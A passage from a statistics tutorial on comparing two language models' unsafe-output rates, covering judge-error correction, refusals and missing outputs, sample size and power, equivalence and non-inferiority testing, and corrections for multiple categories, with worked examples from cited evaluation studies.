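√(q(1 − q)/n + p²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The first term under the root is the usual sampling error, and the other two come from validating the judge. When p is low, most outputs are safe, so the specificity term is much larger than the sensitivity term.

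Suppose reviewers check the judge's labels and find that it correctly labeled 90 of 100 truly unsafe outputs and 95 of 100 truly safe ones. The middle column of the next table assumes that these error rates apply to both models. The last column assumes that reviewers checked 200 outputs from each model separately and happened to get the same results for both.

| 95% interval, in percentage points | Error rates known exactly | Estimated once for both models | Estimated separately for each model |
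|---|---|---|---|
| A's rate (12.9) | 8.1 to 17.8 | 6.3 to 19.6 | 6.3 to 19.6 |
| B's rate (5.9) | 1.9 to 9.9 | −0.3 to 12.1 | −0.3 to 12.1 |
| Difference (7.1) | 0.8 to 13.4 | 0.7 to 13.4 | −2.0 to 16.1 |

B's interval now includes zero, so all of its unsafe labels could be false positives. But if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the interval for the difference hardly changes, because an error in the estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates by nearly the same amount. If the error rates can differ between models, these shifts no longer cancel, and the difference is no longer significant. The conclusion that A is worse therefore depends on the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

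The risk ratio is less stable than the difference even when the judge has the same error rates for both models. If the specificity is 98% instead of 95%, the corrected ratio is 14/8, or 1.75. If it is 92%, the ratio is 8/2, or 4. Both specificities are compatible with 95 correct labels out of 100.

Simulation avoids the approximation in the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated these steps 10,000 times:

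1. Resample the 82 papers with replacement and recalculate the observed rate.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration results.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the three new values.

The corrected rate was set to zero when the observed rate was below 3.2%, the judge's false-positive rate in the calibration set. That estimate is based on only three false positives, and its Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 9.0%, so even at an observed rate of 8%, most of the outputs judged unsafe could be false positives.

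The same procedure works for two language models, with prompts or requests in place of papers. If the analyst assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models, each round should apply one draw of sensitivity and specificity to both. If the judge makes no mistakes in the validation sample, every binomial draw gives 100%, so the draws show no uncertainty, the same flaw that the Wald interval has. Drawing from the beta distribution used for Bayesian intervals avoids this.

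### Validating the judge on each model's outputs

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists as a limitation that the correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs the judge labelled. An analyst comparing two models can check that assumption by having people label a random sample of outputs from each model. These people should not see which model wrote an output or what the judge decided. Hand-picked examples are a poor substitute because they tend to be clear-cut, and a judge that labels those correctly may still mislabel borderline outputs.

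Overall agreement with reviewers is not enough to validate a judge. If 10% of outputs are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with perfect reviewers 90% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. In the cancer study by Kouzy and colleagues, the judge matched the adjudicated human class in 72.7% of 88 pilot conversations, but there were three classes, so this figure gives neither sensitivity nor specificity for unsafe conversations. The study's two medically trained annotators also disagreed with each other at times. They agreed on between 57% and 89% of conversations, depending on which part of the scoring guide they were applying.

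A simple random sample also contains few unsafe outputs. Among 100 of A's outputs there would be about 13, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. It is often more efficient to read every output that the judge flagged and a random half of those it passed:

| | Flagged outputs confirmed unsafe | Passed outputs found unsafe | Estimated unsafe total | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35 of 48 | 2 of 126 checked | 35 + 4 = 39 | 13.0% |
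| Model B | 16 of 30 | 1 of 135 checked | 16 + 2 = 18 | 6.0% |

Reviewers read only half of the passed outputs, so the analyst doubles the number of unsafe ones they found. This method estimates the judge's mistakes on each model directly, so it doesn't need to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both. It is weakest on the passed outputs, where finding 2 unsafe outputs among 126 is compatible with a rate from 0.4% to 5.6%. That uncertainty matters when the judge passed most of the outputs.

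When Arrieta and colleagues compared o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, they reviewed only the outputs the judge had flagged. This removes false positives but doesn't catch unsafe outputs the judge passed, so the observed rate is p × Se, the true unsafe rate times the judge's sensitivity. If sensitivity is the same for both models, it cancels from the risk ratio, but the difference between the rates comes out too small.

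### Refusals and the choice of denominator

Analysts usually count a refusal as a safe output, but they can also exclude refusals and calculate the rate over answered prompts only. The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a study gives each model 300 prompts. Model A refuses 60 and gives 24 unsafe outputs, while model B refuses 180 and gives 18. A has the higher unsafe-output rate over all prompts (8% versus 6%) but the lower rate over answered prompts (10% versus 15%).

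| | Refused | Answered safely | Answered unsafely | Unsafe, of all prompts | Unsafe, of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 216 | 24 | 8% | 10% |
| Model B | 180 | 102 | 18 | 6% | 15% |

B is safer over all prompts and less safe over answered ones. The first rate is the second multiplied by the share of prompts that the model answers, which is 80% for A and 40% for B. (Neither difference is significant, with p-values of 0.34 and 0.16, so a real study with these counts would not settle either comparison.)

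The rate over all prompts estimates how many unsafe outputs a company should expect if it sends these prompts to the model. It is normally the right figure for choosing between models on safety, and it keeps the two groups of prompts comparable. The rate over answered prompts measures how often the model's answers are unsafe, which helps a user decide how much to trust them. However, comparing models on this rate means comparing them on different prompts, because each model determines which ones it answers. If B refused the easy prompts and answered the difficult ones, its 15% rate is a poor guide to how A would have done on the same 120 prompts. When both models receive the same prompts, the analyst can compare them on those that both answered, but the result applies only to that subset.

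Neither rate measures how much refusals reduce a model's usefulness. A model that refuses every prompt is useless, but its unsafe-output rate is 0%. Publishing the three counts lets readers calculate both rates, but measuring unnecessary refusals requires a separate set of harmless prompts. Latif and colleagues say their study still needs such a test and suggest XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

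The analyst must also decide which part of the output to judge. A reasoning model may write out harmful instructions and then refuse in its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore judged both the visible reasoning and the final answer for four sizes of Qwen3. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe-output rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points when they counted only final answers, and by 5.2 to 13.4 points when they counted unsafe content in either part. A company that hides the reasoning from users may care only about the final answers.

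### Failed and truncated outputs

A failed output is different from a refusal because nobody knows what the model would have written. Some failures, such as a dropped connection, have nothing to do with the content, and the analyst can send the prompt again. Hitting a length limit is more likely to depend on the content, since a model that complies with a dangerous request often writes more than one that declines. Judges also fail, and a judge that declines to label the most disturbing outputs removes the cases the study is meant to count.

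Dropping the missing outputs assumes that they would have been unsafe as often as the rest. Best-case and worst-case bounds avoid this assumption by counting all of them as safe and then all of them as unsafe. The next table applies these bounds to two models from the study by Kouzy and colleagues and to VibeThinker-3B from the audit by Latif and colleagues. Kouzy and colleagues excluded 408 of 1,680 planned conversations because a response had failed or been cut off, and VibeThinker-3B often gave no final answer.

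| | Labelled outputs | Unsafe | Rate among labelled | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 38 of 120 | 14 | 36.8% | 11.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 118 of 120 | 42 | 35.6% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 766 of 1,200 | 140 | 18.3% | 11.7% | 47.8% |

Gemma and DeepSeek have almost the same unsafe-output rate among labelled conversations, but only Gemma's is reliable. DeepSeek's Wilson interval, 23% to 53%, accounts for sampling error in the 38 labelled conversations but not for the 82 missing ones. For VibeThinker-3B, the best case would count every missing answer as a refusal, which Latif and colleagues warn against.

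To bound the difference in unsafe-output rates, the analyst counts one model's missing outputs as unsafe and the other's as safe, then does the reverse. Suppose models A and B each have 300 outputs, of which 10 of A's and 20 of B's are missing, and the judge labels 48 of A's remaining outputs and 30 of B's unsafe. A's rate is between 16.0% and 19.3% and B's is between 10.0% and 16.7%, so A's rate minus B's is between −0.7 and 9.3 percentage points, before any sampling error. Using the lower Newcombe limit for the smallest difference and the upper limit for the largest widens this range to −6.6 to 15.0 points. With the same unsafe counts and no missing outputs, the Newcombe interval would be 0.6 to 11.4 points.

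These bounds are deliberately extreme and rarely rule anything out when many outputs are missing. It is then more useful to calculate how much the missing outputs would have to differ from the observed ones to remove the result. Kouzy and colleagues lost 212 of 840 planned conversations in which the user agreed with the medical evidence and 196 of 840 in which the user went against it. The bounds for the difference in unsafe rates run from −18 to 31 percentage points. If the missing conversations in the second group were unsafe at that group's observed rate of 14.4%, the two groups would have equal overall rates only if 42% of the missing conversations in the first group were unsafe, about eight times that group's observed 5.1%. A contrast that large is unlikely, since the two groups lost similar numbers of conversations from the same 14 models.

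## How many prompts are needed, and when no difference can be claimed

A comparison on too few prompts will often miss a real difference, even with perfect labels and no missing outputs. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true rates differ by a stated amount, and analysts conventionally aim for at least 80%. For true rates of 16% and 10%, the chi-square test on 300 prompts per model has a power of only about 59%.

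### The sample-size formula

For two separate prompt sets of equal size, the number of prompts per model is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) / (pA − pB)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. A significant result requires an observed gap of about 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of studies to reach that threshold, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

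For true rates of 16% and 10%, this is 7.85 × 0.2244/0.0036, or about 490 prompts per model. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28 and the number rises to about 655. Smaller differences need more prompts because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Rates of 13% and 10% need about 1,770 prompts per model, and rates of 2% and 1% need about 2,300, even though one rate is double the other. If the prompts come in related groups, the analyst multiplies n by the design effect.

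In statsmodels, `NormalIndPower().solve_power(proportion_effectsize(0.16, 0.10), alpha=0.05, power=0.8)` returns about 487. It uses Cohen's h, so its answer differs slightly from the formula's.

An analyst with a fixed number of prompts can solve the formula for the smallest difference that the study has an 80% chance of detecting. The next table gives this difference in percentage points above the safer model's rate.

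| Safer model's true rate | 100 prompts each | 300 prompts each | 500 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 12.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 14.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 19.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |

With 300 prompts and a rate of 1% for the safer model, the other model's rate must be at least 4.8%, almost five times as high, for 80% power under the normal approximation. That approximation slightly underestimates power at such low rates, and binomial probabilities give about 84%.

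Some published evaluations now report the smallest difference they can detect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds (software that splits up or repeats a model's work) change the safety scores of six models. The plan assumed 500 cases per group and a safe rate of 90%, which gave 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points, close to the 5.9 in the table. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, lists the smallest detectable difference for each benchmark, such as 0.009 for one on extracting information from notes and 0.087 for N2C2.

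The formula requires the true rates, which nobody knows before the study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests estimating them from earlier results on similar data or historical trends, and calculating power over a range of assumptions. For designs too complicated for a formula, the paper recommends simulation. The analyst assumes true rates, generates thousands of datasets from them, runs the planned test on each and counts how often the result is significant and in the right direction. The simulated data can include related prompts and a judge's errors.

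### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. When the standard error is large, a modest true difference can reach significance only if sampling error inflates the estimate. Wickelmaier (2021) points out in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests* that researchers tend to see such a result as a lucky success and conclude that the effect must be large.

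For true rates of 16% and 10%, the exaggeration depends on the number of prompts:

| Prompts per model | Power | Average gap in significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 12.1 points |
| 300 | 59% | 7.8 points |
| 500 | 81% | 6.7 points |

The true gap is 6 points in every row, but with 100 prompts, the average gap among significant results is twice that. The overestimate is proportionally larger when unsafe outputs are rare. If the true rates are 2% and 1% and each model receives 300 prompts, Pearson's test is significant in about 16% of studies, and the average gap in those studies is about 2.5 points instead of 1.

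Card and colleagues call this a Type M (magnitude) error, and they call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Sign errors are rare unless power is very low. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Andrew Gelman and John Carlin's simulation of a study with 6% power. Significant results in that simulation exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

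An analyst who plans a follow-up study from an exaggerated estimate will use too few prompts. If the observed difference between A and B is 6 points but the true rates are 14% and 10%, the follow-up would need about 1,030 prompts per model, instead of the 490 calculated from the observed difference. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter to the decision.

### Power with shared prompts

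In a paired design, power depends on how often the two models disagree. Let d be the share of prompts that produce discordant pairs and δ the true difference between the rates. The number of shared prompts for 80% power is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

In the earlier example, 24 prompts drew unsafe outputs only from A and 6 only from B, so d was 10%. Detecting a 6-point difference at that level of disagreement takes about 210 prompts. With discordant counts of 43 and 25, d was 22.7%, and detecting the same difference takes about 486 prompts, almost the same as for separate sets. An analyst can estimate d from a small pilot run.

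Miller gives a more general version that allows for several outputs per prompt. In one worked example, an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. In another, with 198 questions, raising the number of outputs per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

McNemar's test ignores prompts on which the models agree. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that, when the only aim is to detect a deterioration, testers remove prompts on which the models are unlikely to differ. They cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the prompts on which the models differed. In safety work, removing prompts this way makes both models' unsafe-output rates and the difference between them uninterpretable,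 because the remaining prompts no longer represent the original population.

### Reading a non-significant result

Suppose model B had given 39 unsafe outputs instead of 30 on its 300 prompts. The rates would then be 16% for model A and 13% for model B, Pearson's test would give p = 0.30, and the 95% Newcombe interval for the difference would run from −2.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

As with the earlier counts of 40 and 30, this result does not show that the models are equally safe, because the interval includes differences as large as 8 points. If the true rates were 16% and 10%, 41% of studies this size would still find no significant difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against even a moderate difference. The study did not settle which model is safer, but it makes a disadvantage for A of more than about 9 points implausible.

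Card and colleagues advise against calculating a study's power from the observed difference after a non-significant result. That power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. Here it would be about 18%, and any result with p = 0.30 would give roughly the same number. The interval is more useful because it shows which differences remain plausible.

### Equivalence testing

To claim that two models are about equally safe, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the analyst can claim equivalence only if the test rejects this hypothesis.

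The usual method for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 5 points, one test has the null hypothesis that A's rate is at least 5 points above B's, and the other that it is at least 5 points below. The analyst claims equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the two tests need no correction because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true, so there is at most one chance to reject a true one.

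The analyst can run the same test by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% on its side. For 48 against 39 unsafe outputs, the 90% Newcombe interval runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points. It includes 0 and extends beyond the 5-point margin, so the analyst can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends a 95% interval instead, which is stricter because it leaves only 2.5% on each side.

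Equivalence takes many prompts. If both models have a true rate p and the margin is m, the number per model for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Here 1.28 replaces 0.84 because both tests must reject, and the 20% risk of failure is split equally between them. With true rates of 10% and a margin of 5 points, n is 8.56 × 0.18/0.0025, or about 620. A margin of 2 points needs about 3,850. Both figures assume that the true rates are equal. If the true rates are 12% and 10%, the difference is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, and the study needs about 1,340 prompts per model.

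Testing both models on the same prompts also reduces the number needed here. The analyst replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of discordant pairs, so if the models disagree on 10% of prompts, the requirement falls from 620 prompts to about 345. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this approach to compressed models. In one case, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that certifying equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions.

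That figure is too low for the stated 80% power. Singh's formula uses 0.84, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of rejecting when the models are equal, but both reject in only 60% of studies. Using 1.28 instead raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions, and all of Singh's required sample sizes need the same 39% increase.

The correction strengthens Singh's main finding, that published claims of equivalence rarely have enough evidence. Singh audited 16 such claims about compressed models. None stated a margin in advance, and 10 used only words such as "negligible". Singh also analysed 1,707 comparisons from two public sources, and 69% of those from one source and 78% from the other showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Of the 145 pairs with exactly equal accuracy, 128 still differed on individual questions.

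A difference can also be significant and still fall within the margin. Gringras found that a scaffold called ReAct lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points compared with no scaffold. The drop was significant (p = 0.017), but it also passed the equivalence test with the planned margin of 2 points. Scores for some models and benchmarks changed more than the pooled score, so the result doesn't establish equivalence for each model. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, reports significant gaps between the languages of up to 4.8 points for four models. It treats the scores in the two languages as equivalent within a margin of 10 points, though a 4.8-point gap would have failed with a margin of 2.

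### Showing that a new model is no worse

A developer replacing an old model usually needs to show only that the new one is not less safe, which takes a single one-sided test called a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the new model's unsafe-output rate exceeds the old one's by at least the margin. The analyst subtracts the old rate from the new one and checks that the upper confidence limit for the difference is below the margin. The lower limit doesn't matter, because a large improvement is welcome.

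If both models have a true unsafe-output rate of 10%, a test with a 5-point margin and a one-sided 5% level needs about 445 prompts per model for 80% power. Medical regulators are stricter. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes a two-sided 95% interval, which corresponds to a one-sided 2.5% level and raises the number to about 565. Evaluators have good reason to follow the stricter practice when their results could lead to the release of a harmful model.

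Failing the test doesn't show that the new model is worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on keeping AI agents within a policy, set a margin of 0.10 in advance for the agents' reward on 15 tasks. Four of six variants failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper correctly describes as a lack of power.

### Choosing a margin

The margin determines what the claim means, so the analyst must fix and justify it before seeing the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. For unsafe outputs, the natural requirement is a limit on extra harm. For example, if a company handles 10,000 prompts a day from the same population as the test prompts and can tolerate 50 extra unsafe outputs a day, its margin is 0.5 percentage points.

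Other justifications for a margin are weaker. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gap between its best models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for 3 and 7. The extra results are useful, but a gap between other models can't show that a difference of 5 points is harmless. Under the engineering guide, a margin can also be based on a known noise floor. In *SafeStart* (2026), rerunning the same models on 472 harmful requests changed the rate of harmful responses by up to 2.75 points, so an unchanged model could fail a test of that size with a 2-point margin. More prompts or repeated sampling would reduce this noise, whereas a wider margin would permit more harm.

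A margin of several points is too wide for rare, severe outputs. If the old model gives working instructions for a poison on 0.1% of a set of prompts, a margin of 5 points would allow the new one to do so about fifty times as often. A margin of 0.1 points, which permits at most a doubling, requires about 12,400 prompts per model at the one-sided 5% level. If the company can accept only 100 extra sets of instructions per million prompts, the margin is 0.01 points, which requires more than 1.2 million prompts per model. Few evaluators can run that many. They can instead report the upper limit that their data support, or use harder prompts on which unsafe outputs are more common. However, equivalence on harder prompts doesn't establish equivalence in ordinary use.

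Small permitted increases can also add up. If each release may be up to 1 point worse than the last, five releases could raise the unsafe-output rate by almost 5 points without failing a test. Comparing every release with the same reference model prevents this.

Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that analysts can rarely justify a margin objectively, and propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For 48 against 39 unsafe outputs, the upper limit of the 90% interval is 7.7 percentage points, so the analyst would report with 95% confidence that A's rate exceeds B's by less than 7.7 points. Readers can then compare that figure with the largest difference they would accept.

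Critics reply that such a claim cannot fail, because the data always support some margin, and that an identical repeat of the study would support the same margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that a procedure should be judged by its usefulness for decisions, and that their margin limits the reader's possible loss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes a middle position, reporting margins derived from its data but calling them exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence.

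Reporting a bound works well for a published comparison because its readers have different tolerances. A developer deciding whether to release its own model has an incentive to accept whatever margin the data support, so fixing the margin in advance is better for that decision.

### Testing many categories

Safety evaluations often split their results by category, and testing each category adds another chance of a false positive. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level and no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A report that highlights the one category with p = 0.03 may therefore be describing noise.

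The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/14, or 0.0036. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests are related. Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. For five categories, the steps might be

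| p-value | Holm threshold | Adjusted p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 0.060 | No |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 0.060 | No |
| 0.410 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | 0.410 | No |

Four categories would be significant without correction, two with Holm's method, and one with Bonferroni, which compares every p-value with 0.010. Holm's adjusted p-value is the original multiplied by the number of tests remaining at that step, or the previous adjusted value if that is higher. In statsmodels, `multipletests(pvalues, method='holm')` returns these values.

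Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. Detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at a significance level of 0.0036 takes about 880 prompts per model in each category, or more than 12,000 per model across all 14. If 300 prompts are split among 14 categories, each has about 21, and even before correction a study can detect only differences of roughly 35 points or more from a base rate of 10%. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models within categories of 22 to 67 prompts. In the smallest category, three models complied with 0%, 4.5% and 9.1% of the harmful requests, and no pair differed significantly. With 22 prompts each, a model would have to comply 5 times (23%) to differ significantly from one that never did.

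A strict correction can make a significant result impossible. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five models on 300 harmful requests in their original form and in six altered forms, with a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons. Two Llama models complied with at most 3.33% of the original requests (10 prompts), and none of the changes under the altered forms was significant for either model. No decrease could have been significant, because even if all 10 had become safe with no change elsewhere, the exact McNemar p-value would have been 0.00195, above the corrected threshold of 0.00167.

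The analyst can avoid much of this loss by naming one primary comparison before the study, such as A's overall unsafe-output rate against B's on all 300 prompts. That test uses the full 5% level. The report then labels the category results as exploratory and gives their intervals. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, using one pooled test for its primary hypothesis and leaving the comparisons for individual models uncorrected. An exploratory difference on weapons prompts, for example, can become the primary comparison of a new study with enough prompts to test it.

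If a severe category matters as much as the overall rate, the analyst can name two primary comparisons and apply Holm's method to them. A company may instead require the new model to pass a non-inferiority test in every one of the 14 categories. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a model that is worse by the margin in any category must still pass that category's test. But requiring all 14 passes lowers the overall power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a new model exactly as safe as the old one would pass all 14 only about 4% of the time.
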